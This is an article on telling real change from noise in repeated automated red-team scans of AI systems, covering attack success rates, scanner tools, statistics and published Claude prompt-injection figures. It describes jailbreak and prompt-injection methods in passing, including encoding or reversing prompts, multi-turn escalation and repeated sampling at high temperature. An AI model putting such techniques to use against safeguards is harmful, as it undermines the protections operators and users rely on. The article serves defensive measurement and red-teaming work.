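# Telling Real Change from Noise in Repeated Automated Security Scans of AI Systems

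## Recurring security scans of AI systems and the trend lines they produce

An automated security scan of an AI system sends the system a set of hostile prompts and counts how many of them work. The prompts are designed to make a chatbot reveal confidential data, produce abusive text, write malware or ignore the instructions of the company that runs it. Such scans are part of a wider practice called red teaming, in which security teams attack their own systems to find the weak points first. People used to do this entirely by hand, but software now does much of it. Because the software costs little to run again, an organisation can repeat its scan every night, week or quarter and plot the results as a line.

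A trend line can rise because the system has become weaker or fall because it has become safer, but it can also move because someone changed the prompts, because the scoring software changed, or by chance. Telling these causes apart takes careful measurement and some statistics.

### One scan from start to finish

The target is the system being tested, including everything that shapes its answers: the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), filters, tools and settings. A probe is one attack prompt or scripted attack. The scanner sends a probe, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

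An attempt consists of sending a probe once and receiving the system's answer. Scanners often make several attempts per probe because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful, though some tools count attack goals instead of attempts. Each finished scan adds one ASR to the chart.

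garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA backs, makes a convenient specimen because it prints every step. garak's *Reading the results* goes line by line through a run from July 2023 against GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The user chose a single family of prompts, lmrc.Profanity, which tests for offensive language. garak loaded the model, sent the prompts and collected 20 outputs. Then it ran several judges, which garak calls detectors, over those same 20 outputs. One detector, a keyword list of profanity that refers to animals, found nothing, and garak printed a pass with 20 out of 20 OK. Another keyword list, for profanity about mental disability, flagged three outputs. garak printed a fail, with 17 out of 20 OK and a failure rate of 15%. The whole run took 11.9 seconds.

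GPT-2 gave one set of answers, and those answers scored 0% on one word list and 15% on the other. (A warning about vocabulary: garak uses "probe" for a whole family of prompts such as lmrc.Profanity, while here the word always means a single prompt or script.)

Newer versions of garak report more than a failure rate. According to garak's *Reporting*, each run produces a full machine-readable log, a second log of only the successful attacks, and a summary page that grades the results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). garak also prints hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. Its developers added this because an attacker can keep trying. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, still works if it succeeds one time in five, but its ordinary ASR is only 20%. In their sample output, five prompts score 20% on hit@1 and 100% on hit@5.

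Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent takes more steps to turn an idea for an attack into the prompt that reaches the target. It builds on the Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT), Microsoft's open-source framework for attacking AI systems. According to Microsoft, the agent starts from curated seed prompts for each risk category and can then disguise them, since a well-trained model will often refuse a blunt request. It can write the text backwards, encode it in Base64 or Morse code, change it to the past tense, or work up to the request over several turns. In Microsoft's example, a model refuses a direct question about how to loot a bank, but flipping all the characters can trick it into answering. A language model that Microsoft fine-tuned for this purpose acts as the attacker. Evaluators score each pair of attack and response, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacks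 that succeed.

The criteria for a successful attack vary by category. According to Microsoft's (2025) blog post on the product, when the agent tests for leaks of sensitive data, its evaluators look for text in the format of an account number or similar, and they count it whether the number is real or the model made it up. For prohibited actions, the evaluator checks both replies and tool calls against a policy the customer wrote. An overall ASR that pools such categories therefore combines quite different kinds of failure.

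Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a platform called Prisma AIRS that offers three kinds of scan. *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* lists a library scan, which runs predefined attacks; an agent scan, in which a language model invents attacks and adapts them to the target's responses; and a scan that uses the customer's own prompts. In an agent scan, the attacking model pursues up to ten goals and makes many attacks for each. *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* describes an attack success rate (ASR) over all attacks, a separate count of goals achieved, and a Risk Score that also reflects how sophisticated an attack had to become to achieve a goal. The ASR counts a multi-turn conversation once, by its last attempt, and excludes any attack that ended in an error.

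That last rule looks like bookkeeping. It can move a trend line by several points, as an example further on shows.

### Why organisations scan again, and how often

A scan at launch covers the system only as it was then. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* lists four things that change afterwards: the model, the system prompt, the tools the system can use, and the grounding data (the documents and databases it consults when it answers). A change to any of them can introduce a vulnerability that did not exist at the first scan.

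Microsoft suggests scanning high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra scans after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. The interval should also depend on how often the agent changes. Microsoft calls these intervals a reasonable starting point but gives no data to support them. Even quarterly scanning produces only four scheduled results a year, which is little data for a trend.

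The same guidance advises organisations to compare each scan with earlier ones to find "posture trends". Posture is the industry's word for the overall state of an organisation's defences, and the trend is meant to show whether it is "improving, stable, or degrading". The guidance also advises security teams to add newly discovered attacks to each scan instead of always rerunning the same set.

Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict. Attackers change their methods, so a fixed set of attacks gradually becomes less representative of the real threat. Adding new attacks, however, makes the scan a different test, and its score is not directly comparable with the last one. Microsoft's own example has this problem. An agent passes every scenario at deployment, then fails new scenarios after a model update. Microsoft interprets this as a security regression, but nobody ran the new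 scenarios against the old model, which might have failed them too. The failures need attention either way, but calling them a regression would require running the new attacks against the old version, or comparing only the baseline attacks that Microsoft recommends keeping in every scan.

### Schedules and dashboards

The products differ a lot in how much of this they do for the customer. Microsoft offers the most support for scheduling. Its Foundry Control Plane, a console for managing many AI agents, runs scheduled scans across a fleet of agents and monitors for drift, the gradual change of a system's behaviour. Microsoft seems to have begun emphasising scheduled scans after launch fairly recently. Its documentation for the older "classic" Foundry portal recommends scans only up to deployment, while the documentation for the new portal adds scheduled runs afterwards.

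Prisma AIRS users start each scan themselves. Palo Alto Networks' *Start a Scan* tells them to choose a target and a scan type and press a button. Each scan is then listed with its Risk Score on a page of past scans. *Get Familiar with AI Red Teaming Dashboard*, also from Palo Alto Networks, describes a dashboard that shows the number of targets and scans and how the organisation's AI assets divide into high, medium and low risk. Neither document mentions a schedule or a trend line, but customers can build both because the company provides a connector that lets Cortex XSOAR, its automation platform, launch and monitor scans.

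garak leaves the trend to its users as well. It does compare results, but with other systems: its Z-score places the target above or below the average of models that garak's developers have recently tested, and last week's scan of the same target plays no part in it. The logs hold what a user needs for a comparison over time, provided the user keeps the right one. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, imports only the log of successful attacks, as DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* specifies. That log supplies the top half of a success rate and not the bottom half. Thirty hits this month against twenty last month could mean a weaker target or simply a longer scan.

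The overview page described in *AI Red Teaming*, a manual from the security vendor Netskope, charts the attack success rate (ASR) for the five most recent rounds of testing, with up to three targets per round. A filter lets the user look back between 30 and 120 days. Promptfoo, a testing tool for applications built on language models, gives a sample script for automatic alerts in *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*. The script runs a scan at 2 a.m. every day, calculates the ASR, and stops with the message "Security regression detected" if the ASR exceeds 15%. The scanner garak reports a margin of error with its rates, but Netskope's description of its chart doesn't mention one, and the Promptfoo script compares the ASR with the 15% limit without accounting for error.

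### An invented example: from 12% to 15%

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant and scans it every Monday. This example is invented, and so are all its numbers. The scan has 200 probes and sends each of them five times, which makes 1,000 attempts. One Monday the judge marks 120 attempts as successful, an ASR of 12%. The next Monday it marks 150, an ASR of 15%. On the dashboard the line has risen by a quarter in a week, and somebody will want to know what broke. (With Promptfoo's limit in place the alarm would stay silent at 150 successes and go off at 151.)

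There are four places to look: the target, the probes, the judge, and chance.

The target may really have become weaker. The model's supplier may have updated it, a colleague may have rewritten the system prompt to make the assistant more obliging, or the assistant may have gained an order-lookup tool that an attacker can abuse. The company runs the scans to detect changes like these.

The probes may also have changed, and replacing just a few can shift the ASR. If the company swapped six probes that never worked for six that work every time, those six would add 30 successes and raise the ASR from 12% to 15% with no change in the assistant. Commercial scanners routinely change their probes. Palo Alto Networks updates its attack library every two weeks. Its agent scans generate new attacks each time, and in July 2026 it made their goal categories customisable (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), so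 agent scans from before and after that month may not test the same goals. Microsoft's agent also generates its seed prompts dynamically.

The attempts counted in the calculation can also change while the probes stay the same. Suppose that after the first Monday, when 120 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, the company installs a filter that answers 200 of the unsuccessful attacks with an error message instead of the assistant's usual polite refusal. If errors are excluded, the ASR rises from 12% to 15% (120 out of 800), even though no more attacks succeeded. This is a realistic worry. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) says that failures can pile up unnoticed for hours when a target has an unreliable connection or sits behind content guardrails, which is why the company added a live display of error rates.

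The judge can produce the same jump by wrongly marking 30 of the 880 harmless answers, about 3.4%, as successes. A supplier could cause this by updating the judging model between two Mondays without telling anyone. Prisma AIRS also lets reviewers correct verdicts and recalculate the ASR after a scan, so a point on the trend line can move well after the scan.

Scan results also vary by chance. The same assistant, tested with the same probes and scored by the same judge, will not give exactly the same answers twice, so some weeks will turn out worse than others. Several causes can act at once in opposite directions, so a flat trend line does not prove that nothing changed. If the assistant becomes weaker while the judge becomes more lenient, the two effects could cancel out.

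So is the rise from 12% to 15% real? The two percentages can't settle it by themselves.

### The statistical terms

The estimand is the true quantity that a score is meant to estimate. For the Monday scan, it might be the share of attempts that would succeed if the company sent its 200 probes to this week's assistant an unlimited number of times. Nobody can observe that share, so the company estimates it from 1,000 attempts, which gives the 12%.

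Because of chance, the estimate will miss the estimand by some amount, and the standard error describes how large a typical miss is. If every attempt were independent of the others, like the toss of a loaded coin, the standard error of a success rate p from n attempts would be

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.12 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0103, or about one percentage point. With p = 0.15, it is about 1.1 points. Because the formula takes a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many attempts. The formula is only a first approximation for this scan because five attempts with the same probe tend to succeed or fail together.

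The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 10.0% to 14.0% for the first Monday and 12.8% to 17.2% for the second. The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the estimand. Judging whether the two scans differ requires a calculation on the difference between their estimates, because the overlap between their intervals is a poor guide.

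garak obtains its intervals by a bootstrap. In general terms, a bootstrap draws a new sample at random from the results already in hand, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, does this thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers. The output looks like "45.23% [40.50%, 50.30%]". garak gives an interval only when it has at least 30 results, so the GPT-2 run with its 20 outputs would not get one. Three hits in 20 make a rate of 15%, the same as the second Monday's, but a standard method for small samples (Wilson's) puts the 95% interval at roughly 5% to 36%.

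A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between two scans at least as large as the one observed, assuming nothing has changed between them. If chance would produce such a gap one time in twenty, the p-value is 0.05. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation for the gap. People often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing has changed, but it can't be that, because the calculation assumes nothing has changed. Even a very small p-value doesn't show what changed, since a new judge could produce the gap while the assistant stayed the same.

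All of these tools deal with random error, which moves the score up some weeks and down others. More attempts can usually reduce random error, but they don't reduce bias, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. A judge that misses one in ten real successes will turn a true success rate of 12% into 10.8%, on average, however many attempts the scan has. If the bias is constant from week to week, the trend line is too high or too low but still moves in the right direction. If the bias begins between two weekly scans, it appears on the dashboard as a step, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it. garak's intervals account for detector errors only when figures on that detector's accuracy are available. Otherwise, garak calculates them as if the detector were perfect.

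## Deciding what the trend is meant to measure

The estimand for the invented Monday scan is the long-run success rate per attempt on the scan's 200 probes. It doesn't cover other probes, or the chance that an attacker who fails once will succeed on a later try. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is becoming safer may want to measure something broader. It has to choose what to measure before it plots a trend, because two scores that estimate different quantities can differ even when the assistant stays the same.

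### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. If the 65% refers to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after three, the comparison doesn't show which drug is better, however many patients took part. The paper argues that published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often have the same fault. Running more attempts would not fix it, because that only reduces random error.

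Their remedy starts with a threat model, a written statement of what counts as a successful attack and under what circumstances. It has three parts:

- The success criteria determine whether a given response to a given prompt is undesirable behaviour. In the theory they are an oracle that always gives the right verdict. The judge in a real scan is an imperfect substitute.
- The goal distribution covers what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing. The probes in a scan stand in for this distribution.
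- The conditions cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints, including the number of tries.

Write P for a prompt drawn at random from the goal distribution, L(P) for the target's response, and s for the success criteria, with s = 1 for a success. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ].

An ASR from real probes and a real judge estimates that probability. Two ASRs support a comparison if their estimands are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a valid measurement of its own estimand, which they call measurement validity.

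Three sentences are enough to define what the Monday scan measures. The company might write that an attack succeeds if the assistant reveals another customer's data or promises a refund that the policy forbids. The goals are those behind the 200 probes, weighted equally. The attacker types into the public chat window, has not seen the system prompt, and gets one attempt.

A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which it could measure perfectly. Less extreme versions of this mistake occur in published research. Chouldechova's group examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and co-workers had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and no reasonable reading of a usage policy would forbid answering it.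 Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova's group judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu's group had reported an ASR above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that became more helpful would appear to become less safe on a trend line built from such prompts.

When a chart splits the ASR by category, readers can compare each category with its own past, but a higher line for adult content doesn't show that the system is weaker there. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so the scan may contain an easy test on adult content and a very hard one on hate speech.

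### Whether scores can be compared across time

In an earlier, much more sweeping version of the argument, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every trend line in this field. The later paper instead sets out conditions for a fair comparison. Its main examples compare attack methods or different models, so applying the conditions to one system over time takes an extra step. But the theory doesn't exclude that step, and an appendix gives the earth's average temperature as an ordinary case of measuring one thing over time.

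Suppose the company keeps its protocol fixed, with the same 200 probes, five attempts at each, the same judge and the same scanner settings. The scores from both Mondays then estimate the same quantity for two versions of the assistant. That satisfies conceptual coherence and answers most of the 2024 objection, provided the company claims only that the assistant resists these 200 probes better or worse than before.

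Repeating a test in exactly the same way doesn't guarantee valid measurement. In an example from the appendix to the later paper, a team tests a system on a benchmark, then repeats the identical procedure on a new version months later. The comparison is worthless because the developers have included the benchmark in the new version's training data without telling the testers. A company can invalidate its own comparison with less effort by writing a filter that recognises the wording of its probes. The attack success rate would fall towards zero while attackers who used other wording still got through. A frozen judge can also make more mistakes on a new model's answers than on the old one's, which changes the score even if security hasn't changed.

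A fair comparison doesn't always require an identical procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where a system needs separate tests in English and French. The two tests must share a definition of toxic speech but need different prompts. A security team can therefore change its probes and keep a meaningful trend, but it has to show that the new probes measure the same thing as the old ones, which a team with fixed probes could take for granted.

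### Three questions a trend may answer

People who ask for a security trend usually want to know one of three things: whether the system resists the same attacks better than it did before, how well it resists the attacks in circulation this month, or how well it resists an attacker who studies its answers and adapts.

A trend on a fixed set of attacks measures whether resistance to those attacks has changed. It is the best of the three at detecting a change in the target, because the team holds everything else as constant as it can. But it gives no information about attacks outside the set. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with that model in November 2025, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Fixed sets also become less useful once the ASR is close to zero, because the trend can still show a regression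 but has little room to show further improvement.

A trend based on current attacks measures exposure. Each month the team collects the attacks that people are using and runs them. Suppose the example assistant doesn't change, but the success rate rises from 12% with last month's attacks to 15% with this month's. The rise is real because customers face more danger than before, but it would be wrong to tell the engineers that they broke something.

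The third kind of trend measures resistance to an adaptive attacker, who uses each failure to improve the next attempt. This is closest to what defenders fear, but it is the hardest to keep comparable because the results depend on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade attempts prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In coding environments with extended thinking on, Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 0.3% of single attempts and 10.0% of the time when given 200 attempts to refine an attack.

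VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 0% attack success rate across 200 attempts in a coding environment. For the newer Opus 4.8, it gives 7.03% on single attempts by Shade in coding, with thinking on and without extra safeguards. On a chart, Opus 4.8 would look more than twenty times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.8 may be weaker, but the attacker may also have become stronger, since Anthropic describes Shade's agents as systems that continually improve at exploiting models. The scenarios may have changed too. These explanations can't be distinguished from the three numbers alone. Running the newer Shade against Opus 4.5 would help considerably.

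A zero on an adaptive test also shows only that one attacker failed in a limited number of attempts. On computer-use tasks, Shade had no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic responded by promising stronger attacks, which seems right.

### One attempt or many

The conditions in a threat model include the number of tries, and changing that number can alter an ASR more than most changes to the target would. Let pᵢ be the probability that an attempt with probe i succeeds, and let there be M probes. The ordinary per-attempt ASR estimates the average of the pᵢ. The share of probes that succeed at least once in K attempts is a different quantity, which researchers often write as ASR@K. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^K if the attempts are independent, so

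ASR@K = (1/M) × Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K ].

The per-attempt ASR can be much lower than the success rate within ten attempts. If every probe succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a tenth of the probes always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 10%. The first system is much more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, but a chart of per-attempt ASRs would show the two systems as equal.

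In the invented Monday scan, an ASR of 12% could come from 24 probes that always work. It could also come from 200 probes that each work 12% of the time, in which case about 94 of them (47%) would succeed at least once in their five attempts. Suppose this second pattern is followed by a week in which 30 probes always work and the rest never do. The per-attempt ASR correctly shows a rise from 12% to 15%, while the share of probes with at least one success, also correct, falls from 47% to 15%.

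The at-least-once rate also depends on the number of attempts per probe. If the company doubled its attempts from five to ten and each attempt still had a 12% chance of success on every probe, the expected per-attempt ASR would stay at 12%, but the expected at-least-once rate would rise from 47% to 72%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that sets one method's success over many attempts against another's success in a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, an established method that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled 8 responses under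 each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they optimised the string over 500 steps and then took a single response. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the reported rates don't show which method is better. A fairer test would have allowed GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during optimisation.

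To see how much the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They took 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each under each of the 49 settings. The settings included temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts climbed with the temperature. Although many prompts succeeded less often at higher temperatures, more of them went from practically no chance of success to a slight one, and 49 attempts are enough to turn a slight chance into a likely success. Raising an assistant's temperature could therefore leave the per-attempt trend flat while making it much easier for a persistent attacker to succeed.

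They also measured how much repetition achieves without any jailbreak. When they sent each plain harmful prompt 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's comparison had reached 88% on that model. The two groups used somewhat different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone can clearly produce a high success rate.

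A company can use a scan to estimate ASR@K for any K up to the number of attempts per probe. If a probe succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimate for that probe is 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in five attempts and K = 2, this gives 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The company then averages these estimates over the probes. A team that raises its attempts from five to ten can therefore still calculate ASR@5 and continue its existing trend line.

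### Predicting the rate at many attempts

Real attackers can make thousands of attempts, but most scans can't. A simple workaround is to estimate each pᵢ from a small scan and put the estimates into the formula for ASR@K, but this fails for the hardest probes. A probe with a true success rate of 0.3% has about a 74% chance of failing in all of 100 attempts. Its estimated chance of success is then zero for any K, although it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 95% of the time.

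Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way round this, which they call SABER. They assume that the success rates of the different attack goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The procedure has three steps. The tester makes n attempts at each goal, finds the α and β that best explain the numbers of successes, and then extrapolates. Under the Beta assumption, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is approximately

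1 − ASR@N ≈ [ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) ] × N^(−α) for large N,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The share of survivors shrinks as a power of N, and α sets the speed. (One passage in the paper states that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but the formula gives the opposite.) The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the rate that the tester has actually observed at n attempts:

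ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In an invented example, 40% of goals succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^α, which is 70% if α = 0.3 and 52% if α = 0.1. Two targets with identical results at 100 attempts can therefore have quite different success rates at 1,000, depending on how many goals have a success rate just above zero.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. Its largest error was about 6 points. They also found that the order of two attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, an attack that randomly alters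 letters and capitals had a lower success rate than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. By the thousandth, the rates were 93% and 75%. Two versions of an assistant could also switch order, so a team that plots only one-attempt rates may wrongly pick the less safe version.

SABER depends heavily on the Beta assumption. Under a Beta distribution, every goal has some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a fixed share of goals has a success rate of exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a later study of repeated jailbreaking, tried a version of that extension and still got a poor fit. Some goals in its data succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a long tail rarely did, and a single Beta curve can't describe both groups.

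The fitted α and β apply only to the goals, attack and judge used to fit them, so a team that changes any of these has to fit them again. Five attempts per probe, as in the Monday scan, is also rather few for estimating them. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, estimates of α and β improved substantially between 5 and 10 attempts per goal, and by 50 they were nearly as good as at 1,000.

### Published rates for the Claude models

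Anthropic's system cards show how these choices affect a published series. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic charted results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The attack success rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan took the attacks from an online arena where thousands of people try to break leading models, and kept those that worked on several models.

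If every attempt at every goal had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have been 38% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 attempts is far lower, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others.

These numbers are no longer current. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a different test of indirect prompt injection (IPI), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes that test's results for 1 and 15 attempts.

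| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |

The 4.7% and 0.2% figures come from different benchmarks and estimate different quantities, so the drop between them can't be read as a 96% improvement. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated the older test. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared fairly as far as the benchmark and attempt counts go, but Opus 4.5 can't be compared fairly with either.

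Results can also be mislabeled. VentureBeat attributed 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to coding environments, but Anthropic's coding table, which comes from the Shade tests, lists 0.3% or 0.7% at one attempt, depending on the thinking mode.

The number of attempts can change whether safeguards appear to help, even within a single table. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on computer-use tasks with and without additional safeguards. With extended thinking, the safeguards cut Shade's success rate on single attempts from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is weak evidence that the safeguards backfired, because it may come from a single scenario. All the 200-attempt rates in the table are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios.

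The newest card, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), shows why "safer" needs a definition. The model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. But in tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, it refused users' malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Trends for hijacking by outsiders and misuse by users would therefore differ, and a single average would hide the difference.

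### Scores relative to other models

garak's Z-score, which compares a target with other models, uses yet another estimand. garak's *Calibration* describes the group of models behind it, which the developers call a bag. They look for recent models in three size ranges, from 1 billion parameters to over 100 billion, take no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with openly available weights. For each pairing of a prompt family with a detector, they calculate the average pass rate across the bag (the pass rate is 1 minus the ASR) and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models differ. The target's score is then

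Z = (target's pass rate − bag's average pass rate) / bag's standard deviation.

A score of +1 means the target did one standard deviation better than the average model. garak labels scores between −0.125 and +0.125 "competitive", a band that should contain about the middle tenth of models.

The bag has to change, because old models make a weak comparison group. In an invented example, an assistant passes 88% of attempts in both January and June. In January the bag averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the assistant scores +1.0, or one standard deviation above average. By June the developers have brought in stronger models, and the bag averages 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The assistant's score falls to −0.5, below average, even though its resistance to these attacks hasn't changed.

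garak's developers acknowledge that updating the bag very frequently makes runs hard to compare. The Z-score is useful for a buyer who wants to know how a model stands against its contemporaries. For a trend in one system's own resistance, a team should plot the pass rate or the ASR. If it wants a Z-score trend as well, it can record which bag each scan used and recalculate the old scores with the new bag's averages and standard deviations, as long as the prompts and detectors have stayed the same.

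## Choosing and renewing the probes without breaking the series

garak's developers can replace the models in their comparison group and recalculate old Z-scores afterwards. A company that replaces its probes has a harder time, because it can't send a new probe to last year's assistant unless it has kept a working copy. That makes it hard to keep the attacks current and the scores comparable at the same time.

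### How a fixed set of probes ages

Probes become outdated because attackers find new methods and defenders learn the old ones. People share jailbreaks online, where model developers can collect them and train the next model to refuse them. Engineers inside the company may also read the scan report and write a filter for a probe's exact wording.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how jailbreaks changed over ten months of 2023. They collected 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. They used the votes to estimate how popular each of 76 jailbreaks was on a given day, then drew ten a day at random, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising count. They added about 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and 19,650 harmless requests from real users. They then trained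 a model to detect jailbreaks on the first month of data and used it on the next nine months without retraining it. Over that time, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The change was gradual. A second detector, which retrained itself every week on its own verdicts, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. This suggests that a security team would do better to make small, regular additions to the probe set than to replace it all at once. The evidence is indirect, because a detector's misses show how different new jailbreaks look from old ones, not how often they work. Most of the jailbreaks in the data also come from simulated choices based on votes, and the study covers only handwritten, single-message attacks that work with any harmful request.

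Other kinds of attack can arrive suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested the self-training detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from their data. It caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers. Adaptive attackers have also broken defences against which static attack sets had near-zero success rates.

A team can test for leakage by writing two versions of each probe at the start, with the same goal and technique but different wording, and keeping one version private. Suppose both versions succeed 12% of the time in January. If the public version's success rate falls to 3% by December while the private one's falls only to 11%, the assistant has mostly learned to recognise the public probes. If both had fallen to 3%, the company could claim a more general improvement.

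### What new probes do to the average

Suppose the company with the Monday scan adds 20 newly discovered attacks to its 200 probes, and the assistant hasn't changed since the previous week. The old probes still succeed 12% of the time, but the new ones succeed 60%. At five attempts each, the old probes produce 120 successes in 1,000 attempts and the new ones 60 in 100, so the per-attempt ASR is now 180 out of 1,100, or 16.4%. Promptfoo's sample alarm, which has a limit of 15%, would wrongly report a security regression.

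It is possible to separate this effect from a change in the target. Some probes appear in both scans, some only in the first and some only in the second. Let S₁ and S₂ be the success rates on the shared probes in the two scans, D the rate on the dropped probes in the first scan, and N the rate on the new probes in the second. Let d be the share of the first scan's attempts that went to dropped probes, and n the share of the second scan's attempts that went to new ones. Then

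change in ASR = (S₂ − S₁) + n(N − S₂) − d(D − S₁).

The second term, the effect of entry, raises the ASR if the new probes succeed more often than the shared ones. The third, the effect of exit, raises it if the dropped probes succeeded less often than the shared ones.

The first term can still hide a change of weights. A scanner that makes more attempts with some probes than with others, or excludes attempts that end in errors, gives the shared probes different weights from one scan to the next. Write pᵢ for the success rate of shared probe i, vᵢ for its share of the attempts on shared probes, and a bar for the average of the two scans. Then

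S₂ − S₁ = Σ v̄ᵢ(pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + Σ p̄ᵢ(vᵢ₂ − vᵢ₁).

The first sum is the change on the shared probes with their weights held constant. The second sum is the effect of changes in the weights, and it is zero if each shared probe gets the same proportion of attempts in both scans.

The invented scan's success rate could rise from 12% to 15% even if the rate on the 180 shared probes fell from 13% to 11%. This would happen if the company replaced 20 probes that succeeded 3% of the time with 20 that succeeded 51% of the time.

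| Part of the change | Calculation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared probes | 11 − 13 | −2 |
| Weights | five attempts per probe in both scans | 0 |
| Entry | 0.1 × (51 − 11) | +4 |
| Exit | −0.1 × (3 − 13) | +1 |
| Total | 15 − 12 | +3 |

The ASR rose by three points in a week when the assistant did slightly better on every comparison the company can make. Two points could easily be chance. Removing old probes that rarely worked added a point on its own.

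### The American reading test of 1986

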